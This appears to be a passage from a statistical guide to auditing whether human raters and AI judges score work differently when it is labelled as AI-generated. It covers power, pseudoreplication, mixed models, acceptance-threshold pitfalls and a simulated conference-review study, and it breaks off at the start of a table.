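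The 200 answers cover only 100 questions, so they aren't fully independent. If the label matters more for one answer about ice, it may also matter more for the other. A correlation of 0.2 between the two differences for each question would multiply the standard error by √1.2, raising it to 0.093. Clustered standard errors make this correction by treating the question as the independent unit. The correction is small here, but Miller found that it tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that the correlation between the two differences is zero.

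### How small an effect the audit can find

Power is the probability that an audit will detect an effect of a given size. Miller's sample-size formula, in its simplest form, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

where δ (delta) is the effect the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. Solving for δ with 200 answers gives 2.80 × 0.085, or about 0.24 points.

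This audit would detect a true effect of 0.10 points only about one time in five. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,130 answers, because halving the effect quadruples the number required. Altay and Gilardi found a drop of 0.17 points on a slightly shorter scale, which is also below the 0.24-point limit.

The auditor has to estimate s before the audit, preferably from a pilot with the same evaluator. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) warns that language models' responses often vary less than people's, so a power calculation can make a tiny study look adequate. Lin recommends counting independent units rather than responses.

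### Five runs of an answer are not five answers

Running the judge five times under each label gives 1,000 differences, but the five differences for each answer are not independent. If something about an answer makes the judge penalize it under the AI label, all five runs are likely to show the penalty. Dividing 1.2 by √1000 treats all 1,000 differences as independent, so the resulting standard error of 0.038 is too small. Researchers call this mistake pseudoreplication.

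Let k be the number of runs and ρ (rho) the correlation among the differences for one answer. The correct standard error is

SE = (s / √n) × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

With five runs and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.085 × √(3.4/5), or about 0.070. The auditor can get the same result by averaging each answer's five differences and analyzing the 200 averages. If the auditor used 0.038 instead and the label had no effect, they would still report a significant effect about 29% of the time, rather than 5%.

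The figure of 0.038 is 46 percent too small, and mistakes of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which Messing found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

It would also be wrong for a claim about these 200 answers alone, where only re-rating noise matters and the standard error is about 0.024. Most auditors want to make a claim about answers of this kind in general, for which the standard error is 0.070.

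Adding answers lowers the smallest detectable effect more than repeating runs on the same answers. With 200 answers scored once under each label, the smallest detectable effect is 0.24 points. Scoring each answer five times under each label lowers it to 0.20 and takes 2,000 calls to the judge. Scoring 400 answers once under each label lowers it to 0.17 and takes 800 calls.

Repeated runs are better than setting the temperature to zero, which can hide small effects or exaggerate them. Suppose a judge at its normal temperature gives an answer a 6 in 55% of runs under the human label and 45% under the AI label, and otherwise gives a 5. The average difference is 0.1 points. If temperature zero made the judge always give its most likely score, the difference would be a full point. With rates of 70% and 60%, the average difference would still be 0.1 points, but the judge would give a 6 under both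 labels at temperature zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. An auditor should still use temperature zero if that is how people run the judge in practice.

### Treating teachers and answers as samples

In an audit of teachers, both the teachers and the answers vary. A mixed-effects model estimates the attribution effect while allowing for both. For answer i and teacher j, it is

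score = b + D × L + aᵢ + tⱼ + L × (uᵢ + vⱼ) + noise

L is 1 under the AI label and 0 under the human label, so b is the average score under the human label and D is the attribution effect. The terms aᵢ and tⱼ, called random intercepts, account for some answers being better than others and some teachers being more generous. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ, called random slopes, let the label's effect vary across answers and teachers. In the statistical language R, the auditor can write the model as `score ~ label + (1 + label | answer) + (1 + label | teacher)`.

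Leaving out random slopes can make a result look far too certain. Chae and colleagues tested whether ten AI judges favored their own work when it carried no label. With random intercepts only, the estimated bonus was 0.18 points, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.23. When they added random slopes, which let the bonus differ between judges, it was no longer significant because the judges varied so much.

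If the auditor's claim extends beyond the answers in the audit, the analysis must treat the answers as a sample, just as it does the teachers. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) demonstrates this with invented data in which ten 18-year-olds and ten 75-year-olds rate the attractiveness of ten young faces. The younger group's ratings average 3.89 and the older group's 3.30. The difference is significant when the test treats only the raters as a sample (p = 0.029). But a single face, which the younger group liked far more than the older group did, accounts for about half of the gap. When the model treats the faces as a sample too, the difference is not significant (p = 0.144).

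The 200 answers weren't drawn at random from all possible answers, but *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that random selection isn't required, only that the researcher could have chosen other items. Recruiting more raters doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of texts. If the label's effect varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an experiment with six articles, like Goldberg's, has a standard error of at least 0.5/√6, or 0.20. With 200 answers, this part of the standard error falls to 0.035.

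The same arithmetic applies to teachers. If the attribution effect varies across teachers with a standard deviation of 0.5, an audit with 20 teachers has a standard error of at least 0.11, even with thousands of answers. For AI judges, Lin advises researchers who test fewer than five models to describe those models and not generalize to others.

Some researchers run one test across raters and another across items, and accept a result only if both are significant. Brysbaert and Debeer consider this acceptable but prefer the combined model. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* is more critical of this approach, because the two tests don't keep the false positive rate at the intended 5%.

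Mixed-effects models usually treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, but teachers may not use the scale that way. Nahar and colleagues repeated their analysis with a model that assumes only that the scores are in order, and reached the same conclusions.

### When the judge picks a winner

The calculation is different when an AI judge chooses between two texts. Suppose the judge compares 200 pairs, each with one AI text and one human text, first with correct labels and then with the labels swapped.

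| | AI text wins under the human label | AI text loses under the human label |
|---|---|---|
| **AI text wins under the AI label** | 72 pairs | 16 pairs |
| **AI text loses under the AI label** | 40 pairs | 72 pairs |

The judge chose the same text both times in 144 pairs, the text labeled human both times in 40, and the text labeled AI both times in 16. The AI text won 88 comparisons (44%) with correct labels and 112 (56%) with swapped labels, a net shift of 12 percentage points.

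McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the pairs in which the choice changed. If the labels had no effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, as with a fair coin. The test statistic is

z = (40 − 16) / √(40 + 16) ≈ 3.2

which gives a p-value of about 0.001. In other words, if the labels had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 750 audits. The 95% interval for the 12-point shift runs from about 5 to 19 points.

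With fewer changes, the p-value can depend on which version of the test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe a medical study with 16 changes one way and 6 the other, where different versions give p-values from 0.033 to 0.055. They recommend the mid-p version, whose false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 simulated situations. They advise against the traditional "exact" version because it misses too many real effects.

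McNemar's test requires one choice per pair under each arrangement of the labels. If the judge also sees each pair in both orders, the auditor can average the two choices under each arrangement and analyze the 200 differences between arrangements like differences in scores. Counting the two orders as separate pairs, for a total of 400, would again be pseudoreplication.

### Why the total switch rate is misleading

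The judge changed its choice in 56 of the 200 pairs, or 28%. Re-rating noise also changes choices, so saying that "labels changed 28% of decisions" would overstate the labels' effect.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured this noise by running four AI judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero. Depending on the judge, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed. For the main judge, the rate was about 40% on items where its verdict changed at least once. Two-text audits are especially vulnerable to this noise because they need texts of similar quality, and verdicts change most often in close comparisons.

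In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) correct for noise by rerunning the identical prompt. They calculate an excess flip rate, which is the percentage of verdicts that change after an edit minus the percentage that change on a rerun. If 15% of choices changed on a rerun in the 200-pair example, the excess would be 13 percentage points. Any measure of how often labels change verdicts, including the one Marioriyad and colleagues use, needs a similar baseline.

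The net shift doesn't need this subtraction, because noise is equally likely to move choices in either direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) applies the same logic to judges that decide whether a passage is biased. It tests whether typing errors and other noise change verdicts from "neutral" to "biased" more often than the reverse.

The excess rate is still worth reporting because effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the net shift. If 40 choices had followed the human label and 40 the AI label, the net shift would be zero, even though 40% of choices would have changed, compared with the 15% that changed on a rerun.

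### Which label moved the result

Swapping changes the labels on both texts, so the 12-point shift does not measure how much correct labeling alone lowers the AI text's win rate. Comparing each labeled condition with the blind condition splits the shift into two parts. If the AI text wins 50% of unlabeled comparisons, correct labels lower its win rate by 6 points and swapped labels raise it by 6. If it wins 55%, correct labels lower its win rate by 11 points and swapped labels raise it by only 1, which could mean that the judge gives less weight to labels that don't fit the text.

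An auditor has to have the judge score texts one at a time to learn whether it penalizes the AI label or rewards the human one, because both labels appear in every labeled comparison and a blind condition can't separate their effects. If the 200 answers average 5.0 for clarity with no label, the −0.30 consists of a 0.10-point penalty for the AI label and a 0.20-point bonus for the human label. Chae and colleagues separated the effects of their labels this way, using each judge's blind scores as the baseline.

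The split between penalty and bonus is less certain than their total. If the blind average is too high by chance, the penalty looks bigger and the bonus smaller by the same amount. The auditor should report a separate interval for each.

### Effect sizes

Researchers often convert effects to a standard scale so they can compare studies. Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores, which here gives −0.30/1.5 = −0.20. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

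Paired studies sometimes report a version of d called d_z, which divides by the standard deviation of the differences. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that d_z is the version directly related to statistical significance. Here it is −0.30/1.2 = −0.25. If the auditor averages five runs per label, the differences become less noisy and d_z moves from −0.25 to −0.30, although the judge is no more biased. Auditors who report d should therefore state which version they used.

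The ordinary d can also make a penalty look misleadingly large when a judge's scores vary little. Two of Chae and colleagues' ten judges used two neighboring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. If such a judge's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, a 0.30-point penalty would give a d of −0.60. Brysbaert and Debeer consider the averages and standard deviations the most informative measure of an effect, so an auditor should report those first and add d for comparison.

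For two percentages, the equivalent measure is Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The win rates of 56% and 44% give an h of 0.24. The same 12-point gap between 98% and 86% gives 0.48, because a given change takes up more of the available room when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. Neither d nor h shows how uncertain an estimate is, so each still needs an interval.

### Many labels, many chances to be wrong

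In the running example, each answer has ten versions and is judged on two criteria, clarity and correctness. Comparing the "Written by a human" version with each of the other nine takes 18 tests, nine per criterion. If no label had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 60%.

The Holm procedure keeps the chance of any false positive across the tests at or below 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Suppose the main comparison gives p = 0.0004 for clarity and p = 0.030 for correctness. Both results pass, since clarity is below 0.05/2 = 0.025 and correctness is below 0.05/1 = 0.05.

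Correcting for all 18 tests would make the main effect harder to detect. Lin suggests choosing one or a few main comparisons and applying Holm's correction to those. For a fixed list of secondary tests, researchers can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false alarms. Lin recommends reporting the results of open-ended exploration with intervals and without claims of significance.

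Auditors also shouldn't conclude that two effects differ just because only one of them is significant. If one judge has an effect of −0.30 and another −0.15, each with a standard error of 0.085, only the first is significant. But the difference between them is 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.12, assuming independent errors, so the judges may be equally biased.

### Reporting a null result

Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and in almost all of them the authors concluded this only from a nonsignificant test. A p-value above 0.05 can mean that the effect is negligible or that the study was too small to find it.

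To tell these apart, the auditor uses equivalence testing, which means choosing the smallest effect that would matter and checking whether the data rule out anything that large. Suppose the school decides that an average difference of less than 0.20 points in either direction wouldn't matter. The auditor tests whether the data rule out an effect of −0.20 or lower, and separately whether they rule out one of +0.20 or higher. If both tests are significant at 5%, any real effect is probably too small to matter. This is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.20 and +0.20. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

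| Answers | Estimated effect | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.05 | −0.33 to 0.23 | Undecided. The audit was too small. |
| 200 | −0.05 | −0.19 to 0.09 | Any effect is probably too small to matter. |
| 5,000 | −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.02 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter. |
| 200 | −0.30 | −0.44 to −0.16 | There is an effect, and it may or may not be large enough to matter. |

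The audits with 50 and 200 answers that estimated −0.05 would both have a nonsignificant p-value, but only the larger one provides evidence against a meaningful effect. Showing that an effect is small takes more data than many researchers expect. Even if the true effect were zero, the auditor would need about 310 answers for an 80% chance of showing that it lies within 0.20 points of zero.

Choosing the limit is a judgment about consequences. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking what result would change a decision. A school, for example, could calculate how large a penalty would push a noticeable number of answers below the pass mark. When researchers have no such basis, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect they have enough power to detect. This is practical, but it makes the limit depend on the auditor's budget, so a small audit could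 treat a harmful penalty as negligible.

Reward models have no pass mark or fixed scale, so an auditor could set the limit as a fraction, such as a tenth, of the drop in reward that a planted factual error causes.

### What to preregister

Re-running an AI judge is cheap, so an auditor can easily try twenty wordings and report the one with the largest effect. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data, makes this visible. For the running example, the plan should state:

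- the one-sentence definition of a double standard for each criterion
- the exact labels, prompts and answers, and the judge's version and settings
- the number of answers, teachers and runs, the power calculation behind them, and when data collection will stop
- the independent unit, the formula for the main estimate and the random terms in any mixed-effects model
- the main comparisons, the correction for multiple tests and which other analyses are exploratory
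- the smallest effect that matters, with the reason for choosing it
- the rules for exclusions, missing scores and outputs that contain no score
- the size of the drop that the positive control must produce for a null result to count.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds a check in which the true effect is known to be zero. The auditor can score all 200 answers twice under the human label and analyze the second set of scores as if it came from the AI label. If the method often finds an "effect" there, something other than the label is producing it, such as a model update between the two rounds of scoring. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, implements the paired, clustered and multiple-test calculations.

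Label wordings and prompts usually need some trial and error before they can go into a plan. Lin suggests first registering the plan for developing and testing the materials, then registering the final experiment before the main data collection. If the auditor later finds a better analysis, Lin allows the change as long as the auditor explains it and also reports the result of the original analysis.

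## When the outcome is accept or reject

Many evaluations end in a decision instead of a score. An editor publishes a story or rejects it, and a developer keeps a response for training or discards it. In the running example, the school might ask teachers which of the 200 answers should go into a revision booklet. The auditor can then compare the two labels by acceptance rate instead of average score, but this comparison can mislead even when the answers match perfectly.

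### Equal quality, unequal acceptance

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman described the problem in 1993. It arises when evaluators accept work that reaches a pass mark and believe that hidden quality varies more in one group than in the other.

Suppose teachers can judge part of an answer's quality from the page but have to guess the rest, such as whether the facts they can't check are right. They accept the answer if its visible quality plus their guess reaches the pass mark. The guesses average zero under both labels, so the teachers neither dislike AI nor expect its answers to be worse. But they think of AI answers as more of a gamble. Their guesses have a standard deviation of 1 point under the human label and 2 points under the AI label. If the guesses follow a normal distribution, the chance of acceptance is

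P(accept) = Φ((v − c) / σ)

where v is the visible quality, c is the pass mark and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the guesses. Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

Teachers accept an answer that looks one point too weak only if their guess is at least +1. Under the human label, that is one standard deviation above average, which happens 16% of the time. Under the AI label, it is only half a standard deviation above average, which happens 31% of the time. Teachers reject an answer that looks one point better than necessary only if their guess is below −1, so they accept it 84% of the time under the human label and 69% under the AI label. An auditor who used the weaker answers would report favoritism toward AI, and one who used the stronger answers would report prejudice against it, even though the teachers apply no penalty.

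The same difference in spread can hide a real penalty. The last row of the table shows the results if teachers also take half a point off everything with an AI label.

| | Visible quality one point below the pass mark | Visible quality one point above |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | 16% | 84% |
| AI label, no penalty | 31% | 69% |
| AI label, half-point penalty | 23% | 60% |

Teachers accept the weaker answers more often under the AI label, despite the penalty. If the penalty were a full point, they would accept these answers 16% of the time under both labels, and the auditor would not detect the penalty.

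In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) plotted the same pattern for hiring, including a case in which employers hold Black applicants to a higher standard. He concluded that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists. Average scores don't have this weakness, because guesses that average zero don't change the average score, however widely the guesses vary.

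It isn't obvious which label would have the wider spread. Teachers may expect a chatbot's answer to be either excellent or nonsense, or they may think chatbots are more dependable than students. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback on 90 programming students' answers from OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, and from nine teaching assistants. A teaching assistant often wrote the best feedback, but o1's was better on average. If teachers expect AI work to vary less, every gap in the example changes direction. The direction therefore depends on what the evaluators believe, which an auditor can't see in the acceptance rates.

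### What the Washington audits could show

Heckman used the criticism to question the Urban Institute's hiring audits with Black and white testers. In Washington, employers treated the two testers alike in 75% of 241 audits. Heckman saw only a slight preference for white applicants in these studies and in a similar one in Denver, and argued that even this might result from how well qualified the researchers had made their testers.

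The 75% figure is weak evidence of equal treatment because most of those ties were double rejections. Neither tester got the job in 141 audits. In the other 100, both testers got an offer 40 times, only the white tester 46 times and only the Black tester 14 times. An employer who wasn't going to hire anyone has no opportunity to discriminate. Likewise, if the school's pass mark is so high that teachers reject most answers under both labels, the auditor will see a high rate of equal treatment but learn little about whether the teachers have a double standard.

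Heckman's point about qualifications doesn't depend on how one reads these figures. Researchers rarely reported how their testers compared with ordinary applicants, so nobody could tell whether the testers were above or below employers' usual standard, or the direction of any bias.

Neumark treats a gap caused only by different spreads largely as an artifact, not as discrimination. Real applicants vary widely in quality, while the researcher chooses a narrow range, and a different choice could reverse the gap. In an AI-label audit, whether to count such a gap depends on what the auditor wants to know. To predict how many AI-labeled answers would get into the booklet, the auditor should use answers with the same mix of quality as real submissions and report the plain difference in acceptance. Finding out whether teachers mark AI work down requires separating the penalty from the effect of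 the different spreads.

### Recovering the penalty from two slopes

Neumark's correction works because visible quality matters less when evaluators are more uncertain about the quality they can't see. In the example, two extra points of visible quality raise acceptance from 16% to 84% under the human label, but only from 31% to 69% under the AI label. The auditor can use this difference to estimate the spreads if the audit includes both weaker and stronger answers.

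The first step is to convert each acceptance rate into a number of standard deviations, z, by reversing Φ. For the human label, 16% becomes −1 and 84% becomes +1. For the AI label without a penalty, 31% becomes −0.5 and 69% becomes +0.5. In general,

z(human) = (v − c) / σ(human)

z(AI) = (v − c + γ) / σ(AI)

where γ is the penalty. Over the two points of visible quality, z rises by 2 under the human label and by 1 under the AI label, so the slopes are 1 and 0.5. Dividing the first slope by the second gives the ratio of the spreads, σ(AI)/σ(human), which is 2.

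The auditor then puts both labels on the same scale by multiplying the AI values by this ratio, and subtracts the human values:

penalty = ratio × z(AI) − z(human)

For the weaker answers this gives 2 × (−0.5) − (−1) = 0, and for the stronger ones 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the apparent favoritism and prejudice both disappear. With the half-point penalty, acceptance rates of 23% and 60% correspond to z values of −0.75 and +0.25. The slope is still 0.5, and the formula gives the true penalty, −0.5, for both groups of answers.

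The estimated penalty is in units of the human-label spread, which is 1 point in this example. An auditor with real data won't know that spread in points, but can compare the penalty with the effect of visible quality. Here the penalty is a quarter of the difference between the weaker and the stronger answers. If teachers also expect AI answers to be worse on average, the estimate combines that expectation with dislike, as the attribution effect does.

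When there are many answers and several kinds of visible quality, the auditor would use a heteroskedastic probit model to estimate everything at once. A probit model converts acceptance rates to the z scale, and the heteroskedastic version lets the spread differ between labels. The planted factual errors and scrambled explanations in the running example provide the variation in quality needed to fit the model.

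### When a steeper slope is the double standard

The correction assumes that evaluators add up visible and hidden quality and compare the total with a pass mark. It also assumes that hidden quality follows a normal distribution or some other shape that the auditor specifies. Finally, the planted differences in quality must change acceptance rates, because otherwise there are no slopes to compare.

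The most important assumption is that visible quality counts equally under both labels. In hiring, this means a year of experience adds as much to a Black applicant's perceived productivity as to a white applicant's. For AI labels, it means a factual error lowers a teacher's opinion of an answer by the same amount whether the answer is labeled human or AI.

That is doubtful, because some evaluators forgive people's errors more readily than AI's. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a fallacy lowered ratings about three times as much under the AI label as under the human label. If teachers did the same, the AI slope would be steeper, and the correction would attribute this to a belief that AI work varies less in hidden quality, when the cause was a double standard about mistakes.

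The auditor can partly check the assumption by planting two or more kinds of flaw. If only the spreads differ, the ratio of the slopes should be the same for factual errors as for scrambled explanations. If the AI label triples the effect of an error but not the effect of scrambling, the assumption is wrong for at least one of them. But if the label magnifies the effect of every flaw equally, the ratios will match and the auditor will miss the problem. Asking for scores as well as decisions lets the auditor measure how many points each flaw takes off under each label.

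Neumark tested the correction on simulated hiring data, and it recovered the true penalty when the assumptions held. He then broke the main assumption by making qualifications count up to twice as much for white applicants. The method still found no discrimination when there was none, and when there was some it got the direction right but the size wrong. The pass mark in these simulations was at the center of the distribution, and he adds that the consequences of breaking the assumption are less predictable when the pass mark is elsewhere.

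He also applied the method to the Boston and Chicago résumés, which came in two levels of quality. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. This could mean that employers gave Black applicants less credit for their skills. Under Neumark's model, it is instead a sign that employers saw more hidden variation among Black applicants, although the estimated difference in spread was not statistically significant. The gap was about 3 percentage points before the correction and between 5 and 9 after it, depending on which applicants and background details he included.

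### Thirteen findings of discrimination, then six

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction more widely. Researchers had run more than 80 field experiments on discrimination in 23 countries since 2000, but Neumark and Rich found only ten with enough variation in applicants' quality, six on jobs and four on rented housing.

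The six job studies provided 13 estimates, because some covered several minority groups or outcomes. All 13 showed discrimination before the correction, and only six did afterward. The table gives some of the results, with gaps in percentage points. A spread ratio above 1 means that hidden quality seemed to vary more in the minority group.

| Group and country | Gap before correction | Gap after correction | Standard error after correction | Spread ratio |
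|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish applicants, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 | 6.8 | 0.49 |
| Middle Eastern applicants, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 | 2.4 | 1.03 |
| Malay applicants, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 | 10.8 | 0.11 |
| Chinese applicants, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 | 4.6 | 1.46 |
| Greek applicants, Canada | −3.5 | −16.9 | 20.8 | 1.54 |
| Black tenants, United States | −9.0 | −9.2 | 1.9 | 1.08 |

The Swedish result barely changed because the estimated spread of hidden quality was nearly equal in the two groups. The Malaysian result reversed because the estimated spread was only a ninth as large among Malay applicants as among Chinese applicants. That ratio is hard to believe, and it may mean that employers valued the two groups' qualifications differently.

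The fall from 13 to six overstates how much evidence disappeared. Four of the seven lost findings changed sign. The other three still pointed to discrimination but had become too imprecise to be statistically significant. The estimated gap for Greek applicants grew nearly fivefold, while its standard error grew from 1.7 to 20.8 points. An auditor who plans to use this correction therefore needs a much larger sample than one who compares acceptance rates directly.

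All seven estimates from the housing studies remained significant. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords mostly want to know whether a tenant can pay, which an application can show fairly well, while employers must guess at many more qualities. The complete fact-check in the running example should help in the same way. Teachers have less to guess about correctness, so a difference in spread should distort their decisions less.

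### How many answers sit just above the mark

Evaluators often give a score that someone later turns into a decision. The auditor can then measure the attribution effect on the scores and avoid the problem of unequal spreads. But authors care about the decision, and an average difference in scores doesn't show how many decisions change.

Suppose the school prints every answer that scores at least 5 for clarity, and an AI judge gives 60 of the 200 answers one point less under the AI label. The attribution effect is −0.30, whichever answers lose the point. If all 60 had scored 7 under the human label, they would all still be printed. If 40 of them had scored exactly 5, acceptance would fall by 20 percentage points.

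Experiments on influences other than authorship show similar patterns in AI judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies judges that have seen an earlier score. It counts a score of 4.0 or more as acceptance and reports that changes in scores and in acceptance can diverge near that boundary. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) finds that AI judges and reward models can pick the better of two responses more than 95% of the time in every language tested, yet accept up to 34% more responses in some languages than in others under a single pass mark. Similarly, a reward model that took the same amount off every AI-labeled response would still rank those responses correctly against one another, but a developer who kept everything above a fixed reward would discard too many of them.

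A model that treats two groups alike in one response format may not do so in another. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five AI models identical applications under different names and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. In hiring, names that signaled a Black applicant raised ratings by 0.047 points and lowered the acceptance rate by 0.2 percentage points, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. The results therefore didn't clearly differ between these two formats. Vohra and Ravikiran still recommend testing several formats, because a finding of no bias applies only to the format tested.

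The auditor should therefore report the acceptance rate under each label, calculated with the real pass mark, alongside the average scores. McNemar's test works here too, with answers that pass under only one label replacing changed choices.

### One conference paper, nine statements

Leysen and colleagues traced a label's effect from ratings to decisions. They drew 160 random submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference that requires an AI-use statement, and excluded ten whose statements took up too little space to fit the longest replacement. In the remaining 150, they varied only the statement.

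They based most of the replacements on real statements. Of the 160 papers, 61 reported help with writing at most, 37 with code and 37 with research, such as ideas or analysis. Another 24 described AI doing research work largely on its own. They wrote one statement for each of these levels and added two extremes, "no AI" as the baseline and "AI author" as a positive control. Three more versions of the statement about AI working largely on its own named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for a total of nine statements.

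Six AI reviewers filled in a form based on the conference's own, with an overall rating from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept) in steps of two. Five were language models, two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and three from Google (Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each rated the papers directly in one setting and wrote a review before rating them in another. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. To save money, Sonnet and Argon saw only four of the statements. Every reviewer gave two ratings to each version it received, for a total of 23,652 reviews costing about $1,380.

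Statements about AI assistance had no significant effect. For help with writing, code or research, average ratings differed from the "no AI" baseline by between −0.07 and +0.13 points, and the 95% confidence intervals extended at most 0.21 points below it. Small penalties are possible, but large ones are unlikely for these reviewers and these wordings.

According to the research-agent statement, AI had planned and run the experiments, analyzed the results and drafted the main text, with the authors reviewing each step. Three reviewers penalized this statement. When asked for a rating alone, Sonnet lowered its average rating by 0.19 points and Argon by 0.48. Jev's most likely rating fell by 0.11. Haiku, Flash and Pro showed no significant penalty, although Haiku and Flash penalized some versions that named the agent's model.

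All six reviewers penalized the AI author in every setting. The drop ranged from 0.22 points for Haiku after a written review to 4.12 for Flash when it gave only a rating. So the missing penalties for AI assistance can't be due to reviewers overlooking the statement altogether.

### From a lower rating to a rejection

To turn ratings into decisions, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, as ICLR did in 2026, or 41 of the 150. One AI reviewer decided alone, and every paper began with the "no AI" statement. The researchers then switched one accepted paper at a time to the research-agent statement and checked whether its new rating was still high enough for acceptance.

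Noise in re-rating alone can also cause an accepted paper to be rejected. To control for this, the researchers judged each accepted paper by its other "no AI" review and measured the share that were rejected. They subtracted this from the share rejected under the agent statement, so the figures below show only the extra rejections.

| Reviewer and setting | Average change in rating | Extra rejections among accepted papers |
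|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, rating alone | −0.19 | 18 percentage points |
| Sonnet, after a review | −0.13 | 10 |
| Argon, rating alone | −0.48 | 16 |
| Argon, after a review | −0.32 | 8 |
| Jev, most likely rating | −0.11 | 13 |
| Jev, expected rating | −0.44 | 77 |

Argon's penalty was two and a half times as large as Sonnet's but didn't lead to more rejections, which shows that the size of a penalty is a poor guide to its consequences. The 95% intervals are wide, from 7 to 33 points for Sonnet and from 8 to 24 for Argon, so the figures don't establish that Sonnet's smaller penalty did more harm. Sonnet's effect after a written review was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

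Leysen and colleagues attribute the differences to how finely and consistently a reviewer separates papers near the boundary, and to whether the penalty falls on many papers or a few. For example, when asked for a rating alone, Sonnet gave the same paper a different rating only 6% of the time. Few papers would have lost their place on a second reading without the statement, so its effect stood out.

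The two rows for Jev come from the same reviews. Suppose Jev gives a paper a 55% chance of deserving an 8 and a 45% chance of deserving a 6. Its most likely rating is 8, and its expected rating, the average weighted by probability, is 7.1. If the agent statement changes the chances to 51% and 49%, the most likely rating is still 8 but the expected rating falls to 7.02. This small drop matters if many other papers have expected ratings between 7.02 and 7.1.

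That is roughly what happened. The expected rating took 111 different values across the papers, while the most likely rating could take only six. The agent statement lowered the expected rating for 144 of the 150 papers, and many accepted papers were just above the boundary. The 77-point figure is hypothetical because no review form allows a rating of 7.02, but a company that ranked items by a decision model's probabilities would be using this kind of output.

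In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight decision models, including Jev, with irrelevant cues such as fake citations. Most of the cues mainly changed low-confidence verdicts. An auditor who counts only changed verdicts will miss shifts in the probabilities, which could change decisions under a different cutoff.

### What the simulation leaves open

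Heckman and Siegelman's criticism also applies to the simulation. The researchers switched the statement only on accepted papers, which were all above the boundary. If the agent statement made ratings more variable without lowering their average, some of these papers would still have been rejected, and the control wouldn't correct for this because it measures variability only under the "no AI" statement. The average ratings did fall, so greater variability can't be the whole explanation, but it could account for some of the rejections. Switching the statement on rejected papers too would show whether any of them moved up.

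Leysen and colleagues call the study preliminary and list other limits. They used one wording for each level of AI use, and their agent statement was blunter than most real ones, in which authors tend to write that AI "assisted" or "helped". The language models ran with little reasoning, none of the reviewer models came from OpenAI, and all the papers came from one conference. Real decisions combine several reviews with the judgment of a senior reviewer, which could reduce the effect of one AI reviewer's penalty.

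The number of rejections also depends on what other authors disclose. The simulation placed one paper with an agent statement among papers that reported no AI use. If every paper included the statement and lost the same number of points, the ranking wouldn't change and the conference would accept the same papers. With a fixed pass mark, such as the school's 5 out of 7, the same penalty would fail every borderline paper.

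## What audits of human raters have found

Audits of human raters have found effects ranging from a strong preference for work labeled as human-made to no detectable effect of attribution. Some of the best-known penalties were in ratings of the author, not the work.

### Writing and argument

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) found one of the strongest preferences for text labeled as human. Workers on Mechanical Turk compared a text by a person with one by GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. Depending on the task, they chose the more readable introduction to an encyclopedia article, the better summary of a news story or the more persuasive paragraph. The texts had no labels, correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated") or the same labels swapped. Each figure below is based on 1,800 choices.

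| Task | Human text chosen, no labels | Human text chosen, correct labels | Human text chosen, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
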